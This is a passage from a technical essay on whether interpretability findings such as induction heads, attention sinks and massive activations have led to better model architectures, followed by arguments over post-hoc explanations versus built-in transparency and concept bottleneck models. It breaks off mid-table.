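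2. At the second "Mrs", an induction head in a later layer searches for a position that came after "Mrs", and finds "Dursley".
3. The induction head copies that token, which makes "Dursley" a more likely continuation.

The rule works even for words that never appeared together in the training data, but it can also cause mistakes. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) tracked a model's predictions on the opening of a Harry Potter novel. As induction heads formed during training, the model got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

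The process normally needs two layers, because a head scores each earlier token without knowing which token came before it. Olsson and colleagues tested this explanation by mixing each token's key with the key of the previous token:

k̃_j = s k_j + (1 − s) k_{j−1}

The model learns a separate s, between 0 and 1, for each head. With these "smeared keys", one-layer models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, which ordinary one-layer models do poorly. Deeper models acquired the ability earlier in training. The change was intended to test an explanation rather than to build a better model.

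Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, turned the idea into a design for large models. They applied the same kind of mixing to keys and to values, the information that a head brings over from another token:

k̃_j = α₁k_j + α₂k_{j−1}

ṽ_j = β₁v_j + β₂v_{j−1}

If α₁ = 0, α₂ = 1, β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 0, a single head can match the second "Mrs" to the token before "Dursley" and retrieve "Dursley".

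On artificial sequences, one layer with this change learned induction perfectly, and faster than an ordinary two-layer model with twice as many parameters. The change gave no advantage in memorising fixed three-token sequences, which doesn't require induction. Xu and colleagues also trained models with 2.9 billion and 19 billion parameters, and reported better performance or faster learning. They used private training data, so the large experiments are hard to repeat. Still, this is the clearest case here of researchers finding a mechanism and then designing an architecture to make it easier to learn.

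### Recall in state-space models

Induction heads may also have influenced the design of models that compete with transformers. A transformer can look back at every earlier token, which becomes expensive for long texts. A state-space model avoids this by keeping a summary of fixed size, the state s, and updating it with each new input x:

s_t = A s_{t−1} + B x_t

y_t = C s_t

The output y depends on the past only through the state, so the model can't recover a detail the state has lost.

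*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), which introduced a new layer called H3, tested two-layer networks on two artificial tasks to investigate why state-space models did worse than transformers on language. In the induction task, a special marker appears in a series of letters, and when it appears again the model has to give the letter that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then "a", and has to answer "2".

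| Network | Score on induction | Score on associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Attention (as in a transformer) | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| S4D (state-space model) | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| Gated State Spaces (state-space model) | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |

H3 solved both tasks and improved results on a real language benchmark. But the influence of interpretability was indirect. Researchers had found induction heads inside transformers, whereas the weakness of state-space models showed up in their outputs on these tests. The same weakness was less pronounced on associative recall, a task that draws on ideas about memory from cognitive science. Near-perfect scores on artificial tasks also don't show how much of the gap on ordinary text is due to poor recall.

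In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) credits the discovery of induction heads with improving two models, H3 and Based. Orgad and colleagues claim that the discovery also directly influenced Mamba, whose state updates depend on the input. They don't explain how, and H3 had already drawn attention to the problem, so the influence may have come through tests of recall rather than through new analysis of a network's internals.

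### How often does this happen?

Potts argues that interpretability has produced many improvements and that "one could create a very long list". Besides AlexNet and the state-space models, the examples include the register tokens added to vision transformers and better steering methods, though the latter are not changes of architecture. Potts also counts informal analysis, such as the studies of how transformers represent word order that led to better ways of handling long texts. This broad use of "interpretability" is reasonable, but it makes the claim easier to defend, because almost any careful study of a model's mistakes would qualify, whether or not anyone examined its activations.

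In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) used a network of more than 185,000 papers to try to measure the influence of interpretability research, which they defined broadly to include studies of how language models behave. Among papers outside the field that drew heavily on its ten most-cited works, over 33% proposed new methods. Bias and reasoning were common subjects, while advances in architecture and initial training appeared less often. Of the 50 most-cited papers outside the field, 28 showed no strong influence from it.

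According to Orgad and colleagues, a study by Mosbach and colleagues showed that most citations of interpretability work do not credit it with changes to training, architecture or evaluation. Mosbach and colleagues themselves report that other papers cite influential interpretability work mainly as background, and less often for its methods. They also surveyed 138 people who work on language processing, and 31% considered interpretability research unimportant for engineering large language models. The study may miss some influence on architecture, because it started from papers at two language conferences between 2018 and 2023, and much interpretability research appears at machine-learning conferences or on company websites.

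Even so, people who favour this kind of work say it is uncommon. Xu and colleagues note that many researchers have analysed induction heads but few have used the results to modify transformers. In 2026, Orgad and colleagues called their own examples of useful interpretability "a relatively small fraction" of the literature, and wrote that architectures still improve largely through trial and error.

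A list of successes also can't show how often looking inside a network leads to a useful redesign. If researchers inspect a network, redesign it and gain nothing, they are less likely to publish the result, and nobody will cite it as an example. The multiplication experiments also show that a researcher who correctly diagnoses a failure can sometimes fix it by changing the objective instead of the architecture.

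### Would trial and error have found the same changes?

In at least one case, it seems to have done so first. So, Mańke and colleagues (2021), in *Primer*, used an automated search to improve the transformer. The search tried about 25,000 variants and favoured those that predicted text best after a fixed amount of training, without examining their activations. One of its two most useful discoveries was to mix each head's queries, keys and values with those at the two previous positions. For one entry of a key, this gives

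k̃_j = a k_j + b k_{j−1} + c k_{j−2}

If c is 0, a and b add up to 1, and all three are the same for every entry, these are exactly the smeared keys that Olsson and colleagues described six months later. With 500 million parameters, Primer matched the quality of a standard transformer using about a quarter of the computing power, partly because of its other changes.

The search didn't show why the mixing helped. It also produced changes that made no difference, such as multiplying some activations by −1.12, and it took further tests by So and colleagues to find out which changes mattered. A developer who knows the mechanism can try fewer changes and better predict where they will help.

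An automated search is also limited by the score it optimises. Removing StyleGAN's droplets barely changed FID, so a search guided by FID would have gained little by choosing the new normalisation for faces. It might instead have deleted normalisation, which improves FID slightly but loses control over style. Karras and colleagues could see the droplets, and they kept that control because they understood what the faulty step was for.

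## Did understanding attention sinks lead to better transformers?

Many transformers direct a large share of their attention to the first token of a text, even if that token is only a line break. Researchers have proposed several architectural changes to prevent this. One of these, a gate on the output of each attention head, came from a diagnosis of small models in 2023 and, separately, from a comparison of more than 30 designs in 2025.

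### Why a head cannot do nothing

An attention head uses the softmax function to turn its score s for each token into a weight a, then adds up the tokens' values v in proportion to these weights:

a_i = e^{s_i} / Σ_j e^{s_j}

output = Σ_i a_i v_i

Dividing by the sum makes the weights add up to 1, whatever the scores are. If four tokens all score 0, each gets a weight of 0.25. If all four score −100 because none is relevant, each still gets 0.25, and the head adds a mixture of irrelevant values to the residual stream.

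A head can avoid this by giving one token a much higher score than the rest. With scores of 5, 0, 0 and 0, the first token gets an attention weight of 148.4/151.4, or about 0.98, and the others get less than 0.01 each. If the first token's value vector is close to zero, so is the head's output.

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, named such tokens attention sinks. They wanted language models to handle very long conversations without running out of memory, and tried keeping the keys and values of only the most recent 1,024 tokens. This failed as soon as the first tokens dropped out. Llama-2-13B's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, reached 5,158. When they kept the first four tokens and the most recent 1,020, perplexity was 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position mattered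 far more than their content.

The softmax formula explains the collapse. In the example above, removing the first token raises the weight of each remaining token from under 0.01 to 0.33, so the head passes on information that had barely contributed to its output. Xiao and colleagues suggest that early tokens become sinks because every later token can attend to them. Keeping four of these early tokens allowed several models to run stably on 4 million tokens, although the models still could not use text that had left the recent window.

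### Massive activations and the harm they do

Sink tokens also tend to have a few enormous activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found at most four among about 40,000 in a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B. The largest was over 2,600, while the median size was 0.2. They called an activation massive if its size was above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median.

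Setting these few activations to zero at one layer cut the model's average accuracy on five benchmarks from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting them to their average over 100 texts left it at 68.94%. The model therefore depends on them, but they carry almost no information about the input text. They work like constants missing from the architecture. When Sun, Chen and colleagues trained models with an extra constant key and value in each head, massive activations did not develop.

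Large constants cause trouble when engineers quantise a model, which means storing its numbers at lower precision so that it needs less memory and computation. With 8 bits, an activation can take only 256 levels. If these cover the range from 0 to 2,000, they are about 8 apart, and an activation of 0.2 becomes 0. Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, trained versions of BERT whose perplexity rose from 4.49 to an average of 1,294 after 8-bit quantisation, with wide variation between runs. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that even with 16 bits, some activations in Google's Gemma 3 became infinite because they exceeded the largest number that one common 16-bit format can hold.

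### Register tokens

Vision transformers cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) set out to explain why a method for finding objects in photographs worked well with the image model DINO but poorly with its successor, DINOv2. Maps of DINOv2's attention contained bright spots in empty parts of the background. These came from about 2% of the tokens, whose activations were roughly ten times as large overall as those of other tokens.

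A linear probe could identify a patch's position from 41.7% of ordinary tokens but only 22.8% of the unusual ones. The unusual tokens were much better for recognising the subject of the whole image, giving 79.1% accuracy on a benchmark of aircraft photographs, against 17.1% for ordinary tokens. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network was overwriting redundant patches with information about the whole image.

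They therefore added a few learned tokens, called registers, to the input and discarded them at the end. The large activations disappeared from the patches. DINOv2's score for finding objects rose from 35.3 to 55.4 on one benchmark, though the score of another model, OpenCLIP, fell slightly. Other researchers had already used similar tokens in translation models, but the diagnosis provided a reason to use them in vision models.

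The diagnosis may have been incomplete. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that registers also hold massive activations that don't depend on the image, and proposed that they too act as constants. Both accounts could be right, because a token can hold constants in a few entries and information about the image in the rest.

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, then showed that a trained model could gain most of the benefit of registers without retraining. They traced the large activations in OpenCLIP to fewer than ten neurons. They copied each neuron's highest activation to one extra, untrained token and set the neuron to zero on all other tokens. The same method raised DINOv2's score for dividing images into regions from 48.2 to 49.1, matching a version trained with registers. When they set the neurons to zero without moving the activations,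 OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet dropped by about 20%. The diagnosis was precise enough to repair a trained network, unlike most of the diagnoses behind the language model edits described earlier, and it made the new architecture less necessary.

### A gate derived from a diagnosis

Bondarenko and colleagues had looked for the origin of large activations before attention sinks had a name. In BERT, more than 97% of these outliers occurred at punctuation marks and separators. One head gave such tokens nearly all its weight, and their values were small, so it added almost nothing to the residual stream. The researchers proposed the following explanation:

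1. Some heads need to leave a token unchanged. They do so by putting their weight on an uninformative token with a small value.
2. To bring the other weights close to zero, the scores have to differ greatly.
3. Layer normalisation shrinks large activations before the head receives them, so the MLP before it has to produce even larger ones.
4. Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero. Training therefore keeps widening the gap, and the outliers keep growing.

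This account suggested two changes. One, clipped softmax, stretches the weights slightly and cuts off the ends:

a′ = clip((ζ − γ)a + γ, 0, 1)

The clip function turns anything below 0 into 0 and anything above 1 into 1. With γ = −0.03 and ζ = 1, the small weights in the example with scores of 5, 0, 0 and 0 become exactly zero, so widening the gap between the scores further during training would bring no benefit. In BERT, these settings reduced the largest activation from 735 to 20 and the perplexity after quantisation from 1,294 to 4.55. With γ = −0.003, the largest activation was still 688.

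The other change was a gate:

output′ = σ(g) × output

A small learned layer computes g from the token's current activations, and σ maps g to a number between 0 and 1. When σ(g) is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing, whichever tokens it attends to.

Here the diagnosis clearly came before the design. But Bondarenko and colleagues ran their main experiments on small models, including a language model with 125 million parameters, and they wanted to make models easier to quantise, not more capable.

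Other proposals change the softmax itself. In 2023, Evan Miller suggested adding 1 to the denominator:

a_i = e^{s_i} / (1 + Σ_j e^{s_j})

If four tokens all score −5, each now gets about 0.007 instead of 0.25. Replacing the 1 with e^b, where each head learns its own b, gives each head an adjustable sink score that belongs to no token. Xiao and colleagues tested Miller's version in a model with 160 million parameters and found that it still relied on early tokens. Perplexity was 19.90 when they kept one early token and 18.01 when they kept four. A model trained with a learned sink token at the start of every text reached 18.01 with that token as the only early one kept.

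A more radical option is to apply a sigmoid to each attention score separately, so that the weights don't have to sum to 1. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found no sinks in models of this kind with up to 1 billion parameters. This is good evidence that softmax's normalisation is at least part of the cause of sinks.

### The same gate, found by a search

In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), Qiu, Wang and colleagues, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen team, tested gates in much larger models. Their work started from a result about Switch Heads, not from attention sinks. Switch Heads is a design that uses σ to choose between several versions of a head's components. It improved the model even when there was only one version to choose, which suggested that the multiplication by σ was responsible.

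They then compared more than 30 variants, varying the position and type of the gates. The table shows results for a model with 15 billion parameters trained on 400 billion tokens. The last column gives the largest activation in each layer, averaged over the layers.

| Gate | Perplexity | Attention on first token | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.026 | 46.7% | 1,053 |
| On each entry of each head's output | 5.761 | 4.8% | 94 |
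| One for each head's output | 5.792 | 7.3% | 98 |
| On the output, shared by all heads | 5.801 | 30.1% | 286 |
| On the values, before attention | 5.820 | 29.7% | 125 |
| On the output, with fixed settings | 5.917 | 36.4% | 471 |
| On the output, never below 0.5 | 5.900 | 45.1% | 892 |

The best gate nearly eliminated the sink and lowered perplexity more than adding attention heads or other parameters did. But removing the sink can't account for the whole improvement, because a gate that never fell below 0.5 hardly changed the sink yet produced almost half of the reduction in perplexity. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to the nonlinear step that a gate adds between two multiplications by weights.

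The gate also prevented some training failures. At one high learning rate, training broke down for the ordinary model but not for the gated one. The researchers suggest that smaller activations reduce rounding errors. But training still failed when they capped what each layer could add to the residual stream, so large activations there are not the only cause.

On RULER, a test of long-context ability, the score at 128,000 tokens rose from 31.65 without the gate to 58.82 with it. These figures come from different training runs from those in the table, on 3.5 trillion tokens, and they depend on YaRN, a method that stretches a model's context window after training. Before YaRN, the scores at 32,000 tokens were almost equal, at 79.50 without the gate and 79.77 with it. After YaRN, they fell to 37.94 and 72.88 respectively. The gate therefore seems to help a model keep more of its performance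 when its context window is stretched, rather than make it much better at using long texts in general. Qiu and colleagues offer no rigorous explanation for this.

Qiu and colleagues say they found this version of the gate by comparing different gates, and linked it to attention sinks only afterwards. But Bondarenko and colleagues had derived much the same gate from a diagnosis two years earlier, and Qiu and colleagues describe that work as the closest to theirs. The comparison added evidence that the gate improves large models' predictions and training, which the diagnosis had given little reason to expect.

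Researchers are still working out why gating succeeds. Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, call the 2025 explanation "largely phenomenological". In a gated model with about 1 billion parameters, they found that the gate preserved 74% of the variation between tokens along directions closely tied to sinks and 94.5% along others. When they replaced each head's gate values with their average, the figures rose to 95.7% and 99%, so the gate does more than scale down the whole output.

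### A fault or a learned gate?

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trained many versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, changing one part of the recipe at a time. The sink ratio in the table measures how widespread sinks are.

| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
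| Normalisation replaced by a function that bounds each entry | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate that depends on the current activations | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Gate with fixed settings | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| Training only on predictions after the first 1,024 tokens | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Sinks and massive activations can evidently occur separately. Extra normalisation removed most of the massive activations but left the sinks, while training only on later predictions reduced the sinks but left the massive activations. In ordinary transformers they occur together because normalisation turns every token with massive activations into nearly the same list of numbers, which gives attention heads a stable target for unwanted attention. The models without massive activations formed sinks in other ways.

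Researchers disagree about how massive activations arise. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced them to one early layer and found that sinks appear in the next. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested an assumption that Sun, Canziani and colleagues had made about the MLP in that layer, and found that it roughly held in only one of six models. They identified a simpler trigger, a single entry in the MLP's input, which was entry 894 in a small Llama model. When they gave the MLP random inputs, massive activations appeared if they moved the largest value to that entry, but not if they moved it to other entries.

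The gating results suggest that sinks are useful. Only a gate that depended on the current activations removed them, and perplexity hardly changed. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that a sink is itself a learned gate that lets a head ignore distant text when only nearby words matter. This would explain why sinks became rare when training excluded predictions from short contexts.

The training objective also affects how much attention goes to sinks. In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) trained tiny transformers to look up an answer in a sequence. Models that also had to predict every token along the way put 31.6% of their attention on the first token, while models that had to give only the answer put 4.9% there and found the answer about as often. Softmax makes sinks useful when a head has nothing to contribute,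 and the training task determines how often that happens.

Whether a sink counts as a fault therefore depends partly on whether developers can still change the design. A new model with a gate can do without a sink, but removing the sink from a model that is already trained may make it collapse. Shi and colleagues argue for weakening sinks moderately in existing models. When they masked some of the inputs that sustain the sink in a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, its score on each of five benchmarks rose by less than one percentage point.

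### Released models and million-token contexts

Developers have already adopted the gate. Kim and colleagues report that Alibaba's Qwen3-Next uses it. Rizwan and colleagues report that Kimi K3, a Chinese model that accepts a million tokens, uses it in 24 of its 93 layers. The other 69 use a form of attention that keeps a fixed-size summary of earlier text.

As of September 2026, nobody had shown that the gate prevents sinks at that length. Rizwan and colleagues point out that the published measurements stop at 128,000 tokens, and that Kimi K3's technical report gives benchmark scores but no measurements of where attention goes. Their own pilot used models with about 1 million parameters and texts of at most 768 tokens. Attention on the first token was 31.6% without the gate and 26.1% with it, but this difference is much smaller than the spread across three runs of the ungated model, which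 ranged from 8.9% to 45.5%. The gates also stayed mostly open, averaging 0.686 compared with 0.116 in the 15-billion-parameter model, so the pilot hardly tested the mechanism.

In a planned test of Kimi K3, attention sinks will count as fixed if the first token receives less than 5% of attention at every input length. A low figure would not show how much the gate contributed, because most of the layers have changed too, so the plan includes a comparison with a model that has the gate but uses ordinary attention in every layer.

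## Should transparency be built in instead of recovered afterwards?

The gate on attention heads changed an architecture to remove one particular fault. Supporters of built-in transparency want to design models so that people can read the reasons for a decision directly, before anyone knows what the faults will be. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the best-known argument for this, which has three premises:

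1. A post-hoc explanation can't match the model everywhere, because an explanation that did would be the model.
2. People who make high-stakes decisions, such as whether to grant bail, need explanations that do match.
3. Interpretable models are often just as accurate, so using one usually costs nothing in performance.

### Can people trust an approximate explanation?

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that imitates most of what the original does. Rudin argues that if this model agrees with the original 90% of the time, nobody can trust it, because a tenth of its explanations are wrong. That is slightly too strong, since anyone who can run both models on a case can see whether their answers agree.

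Two models can agree on an answer for different reasons. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. This model used race, so ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin points out that COMPAS may instead have used information correlated with race, such as age. Heat maps can also be uninformative. In one of Rudin's examples, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same on a photograph of a dog.

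The premise is a weaker objection to methods that make narrower claims. "Removing this head lowers the score by 0.2" can be exactly true while leaving out nearly everything else about the model. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) accepts that methods which intervene on a network's components are more faithful in individual cases, but notes that it is hard to combine many small findings into an account of the whole model. The premise is also partly true by definition, because if researchers explained a network completely, Rudin would call that network interpretable.

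### Do high-stakes decisions need explanations?

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) argues that machine learning developed through work on low-stakes tasks such as handwriting recognition and online advertising. In a high-stakes decision, even one error could be unacceptable.

Rudin also gives practical reasons for building transparency in. A judge has to combine a risk score with facts that the model lacks. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and a judge who doesn't know this can't allow for it properly. COMPAS also needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If each has an independent 1% chance of being entered wrongly, about 73% of forms will contain a mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). With three pieces of information, only 3% would.

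Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, agree that post-hoc explanations are unfaithful, but want experts to test a model's outputs instead of explaining them to users. Doctors have used acetaminophen (paracetamol) safely for decades without fully understanding its mechanism, because clinical trials showed that it works. Afroogh and colleagues also cite a study of 457 clinicians in which a biased AI system with explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations did not help the clinicians notice the bias. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* reports a related argument by Watson and colleagues that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best results on average, even if it is opaque.

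Testing outputs works well as long as the model is used in conditions like those of the test. Rudin describes an X-ray classifier that had learned to recognise the word "portable" on the images, which indicated the type of machine. A trial in a hospital with the same machines could easily have missed this. However, Rudin says that even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed the problem. This fits Adebayo and colleagues' finding that attribution maps generally highlighted visible tags. The case therefore supports looking inside a model, but not specifically building in transparency.

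### Accuracy with and without meaningful inputs

On data from Broward County, Florida, COMPAS was no more accurate than three rules that a program called CORELS had found. The rules predict an arrest within two years if a person:

- is male and aged 18 to 20,
- is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, or
- has more than three earlier offences.

The comparison with COMPAS shows that a secret model had no advantage over a simple one. It doesn't show that simple rules can match a neural network, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin believes it would be interpretable if its owner published it. Rudin's work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid is more relevant. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, but interpreting the results helped the researchers correct the data and improve their predictions significantly.

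Both examples use structured data, that is, tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of arrests. Rudin says the claim about accuracy applies particularly to such data, though some kinds of interpretability are also possible in image models without a loss of accuracy. A language model receives tokens and has to learn most of its useful features itself. Zhang and colleagues report that transparent designs usually do worse than ordinary ones on large, complex tasks, and Gao and colleagues note that researchers have tested most of them only at small or moderate scale. Steerling-8B is an attempt to close this gap. Its developers say it comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized models trained on more compute.

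One of Rudin's policy proposals would produce better evidence by requiring organisations that introduce an opaque model for high-stakes decisions to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

It is also uncertain how much an "interpretable" model explains. *No silver bullet* points out that the term has no rigorous definition and argues that such models need explaining too. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) cites a study in two public policy areas, which found that interpretable models were not necessarily more explainable than black boxes.

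### Training a model to be explained

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) at Guide Labs, the company that developed Steerling-8B, apply a newer version of the argument to language models. They argue that ordinary training rewards accurate predictions but not parts that people can read, so post-hoc tools look for a structure that may not exist. They propose deciding which explanations people will need and training the model to support them.

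Suppose a version of the pneumonia model adds up contributions from named concepts to get its risk score:

score = Σ_c φ_c + ρ

Here φ_c is the contribution of concept c, and ρ is the part of the score that no named concept accounts for. For one patient, age contributes 3, heart disease 2 and asthma −2, and ρ is 1, so the score is 4. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues would call the model "inherently interpretable" if it met five conditions:

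1. **Nativeness:** the explanation refers to values that the model uses to compute its output. The asthma value has to be one of the numbers in the sum. A probe that finds asthma in activations that the score ignores would not qualify.
2. **Agreement:** the explanation correctly predicts the effect of a change. Setting the asthma value to zero should raise the score from 4 to 6, within an agreed margin of error.
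3. **Validity:** training has prepared the model for the change. Zero is a fair test if the model saw many patients without asthma. A value far outside the range in the training data would not be.
4. **Interpretation:** the label describes what the value represents. If the "asthma" value also carries information about the patient's sex, the label is incomplete, even though the sum is still correct.
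5. **Coverage:** named concepts account for a large enough share of the output, and the model reports the rest. If ρ were 3.8 out of a score of 4, the explanation would be exact but almost useless.

Each condition requires a change in training. To build such a model, developers label the training data with concepts, make the prediction pass through those concepts, hide parts of the input so that the model learns to handle gaps, and penalise it for relying on ρ. Using the same list of concepts in every training run helps with the problem of non-unique explanations, because explanations from different runs are at least in the same terms, although two runs could still give asthma different weights.

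The guarantee covers only which parts of the input mattered, which concepts contributed, and which training examples the model represents most similarly to its output. This similarity does not show that the examples caused the output. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues say that they do not explain every neuron or attention head. In the hospital example, the sum shows that asthma lowered the score, but not how the network inferred that the patient had asthma.

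Some older language models gave each word an attention weight, which researchers read as a measure of the word's importance. But the models applied these weights to activations in which another part of the network had already mixed information from different words, so a large weight did not mean that the word at that position mattered.

The central argument is also a reason to test each post-hoc finding, but it doesn't show that there is nothing to find. A network may contain structures it was not explicitly trained to develop. Induction heads in transformers are an example, and researchers have found them and confirmed what they do. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues accept that post-hoc methods can succeed in principle, but object that nothing guarantees it.

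They also have a commercial interest in the answer. Guide Labs builds and sells such models, has venture-capital backing, and introduced a platform called Clarity in June 2026. Its chief executive, Julius Adebayo, led the tests of attribution maps on networks with planted bugs. In *Interpretable Intelligence*, Adebayo writes that reverse engineering has produced plausible explanations but not systems that people can reliably steer. Readers can judge the five conditions on their merits, but the company's claims about its own models need independent tests.

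### When an approximation is good enough

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that an approximate explanation of a model can support knowledge if researchers state its limits and test it, a standard Oh calls "bounded factivity". Human experts often make good decisions but explain them inaccurately, and people trust these experts because of their record. Scientists also learn from models that they know are simplified.

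For example, attribution scores from a medical model might suggest a biological mechanism, which researchers can then compare with other evidence. The scores are useful if the mechanism turns out to be real, even if they described the model imperfectly. This defence is weaker when people want to understand the model itself, as they do after a failure. In addition, Oh limits the defence to models that predict scientific outcomes and excludes generative models, such as language models.

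Still, approximations of a network can improve in the same way. Barez and colleagues describe three teams' attempts to explain networks that had learned group operations, which are rules for combining mathematical objects such as rotations. The second team argued that the first team's explanation was incomplete and proposed another. The third showed that both were incomplete and found a broader explanation that included them. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers always state how much of the model their explanation covers. Finding "no deception circuit" would mean little if the analysis had covered only 30% of the computation.

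### Making faithfulness measurable

Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, argue that both camps have repeatedly trusted explanations that later proved unfaithful. One alternative they describe is to train an ordinary model so that people can measure how faithful an explanation is:

1. During training, developers hide parts of the input at random, and the model learns to make predictions from what remains.
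2. After training, an attribution method ranks the words of a text by importance.
3. The developers hide the highest-ranked words. If those words really mattered, the prediction should change a lot.
4. An algorithm searches for the ranking that does best on this test.

The network can already handle gaps, so this test avoids the problem of unfamiliar inputs that affects ordinary deletion scores, and running it requires no retraining. The method needs no special architecture, and researchers have applied it to general-purpose language models such as RoBERTa. Andreas Madsen, its first author, also co-wrote the Guide Labs paper, which extends the idea from fine-tuning to a model's initial training in order to meet the validity condition.

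This approach is limited because searching through possible rankings is difficult, and hiding one of two redundant words may still change nothing. Even a faithful ranking shows only which words mattered, so a developer who wants to know the mechanism still has to look inside the network.

### Failures that nobody listed

A model whose explanations use named concepts is most useful when its list includes the right concepts. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues describe two hiring filters that Fuller and colleagues investigated. A hospital hiring people to enter patient data into a computer used a filter that accepted only candidates with computer programming experience. The other filter rejected applicants for a clerk's job if they did not mention floor-buffing, a way of polishing floors. Few people would have thought to include floor-buffing in a list of concepts to monitor. A longer list makes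 such gaps less likely, and a large value of ρ would warn a developer that something is missing without identifying it.

Built-in transparency also does little for models already in use. Guide Labs' conditions can be applied during fine-tuning, but with weaker guarantees. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* notes that old or inaccessible systems can only have explanations added afterwards. Many companies also lack the expertise to develop their own transparent models, according to Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, and instead buy general-purpose models, whose failures still have to be diagnosed.

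### Constraints on meaning and constraints on structure

Developers can build transparency into a model in two ways. They can constrain meaning by tying part of the model to a concept they have named, such as asthma, or they can constrain structure by limiting how the parts connect or how many are active at once, without deciding what each part represents. Weight-sparse transformers, in which most weights are zero, are an example of the second.

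An additive model is another:

F(x) = f₀ + Σ_i f_i(x_i)

In an additive model, each input x_i has its own function f_i, which a person can plot as a curve. An additive pneumonia model would show that asthma lowers the predicted risk, even if nobody had suspected it. This works because the inputs are table columns that already have names. The parts of a language model don't come with names, even if its structure is simple, which may be one reason Rudin's evidence does not carry over.

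*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) argues that a system becomes easier to explain mechanistically the more its design supports localisation, the assignment of particular functions to particular parts. But Gao and colleagues warn that a sparse network's features may still respond to several unrelated things. Modular designs have a similar problem. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many small networks, so a developer can see which ones handled it. However, ordinary training mainly encourages the router to spread tokens evenly across the networks, and its choices may have little to do with the subject of the text.

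Named concepts suit failures that developers can anticipate. A hospital worried about asthma can monitor asthma's contribution to the model's predictions from the first day. Constraints on structure are better suited to unforeseen failures, because the network can form whatever parts its task requires and an investigator can interpret them later. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, recommending sparse autoencoders for finding concepts that nobody specified in advance, such as those that predict which news headlines people will click on.

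Both forms still require post-hoc methods, to find out what the parts of a sparse or modular network do and to check that named concepts match their labels. In the hospital model, a developer could train a probe to predict patients' sex from the "asthma" value. If it did better than a probe given only their true asthma diagnoses, the value would contain information about sex that its label doesn't cover.

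## How do models that compute through named concepts work, and can they be corrected?

A concept bottleneck model predicts a set of named concepts from its input, then uses only those predictions to produce its output. A person who sees that a predicted concept is wrong can replace it and have the model recalculate its output. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues named the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) and tested it on knee X-rays and photographs of birds.

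### Overwriting a wrong concept

The model works in two stages:

ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

The network g estimates concepts such as "bone spur" and "narrow joint space" from an X-ray x. A smaller network, f, turns these estimates into a grade for the severity of arthritis. Suppose f is 1.5 × spur + 1.0 × narrowing, and g has set both concepts to 1. The grade is 2.5. If a radiologist sees that the "spur" is a flaw in the image and sets it to 0, the grade falls to 1.0.

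Training requires examples that people have labelled with both the concepts c and the answer y. In joint training, the two networks learn together by minimising

L = L_task(ŷ, y) + λ Σ_j L_concept(ĉ_j, c_j)

The first term penalises wrong answers, the second penalises wrong concepts, and λ sets the balance between them. In sequential training, developers train g first and then train f on g's predictions. In independent training, they train f on the true concept labels instead.

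Koh and colleagues used 10 concepts to grade arthritis in X-rays on a scale from 0 to 3, and 112 concepts to classify birds into 200 species.

| Model | Typical error in arthritis grade | Bird species wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
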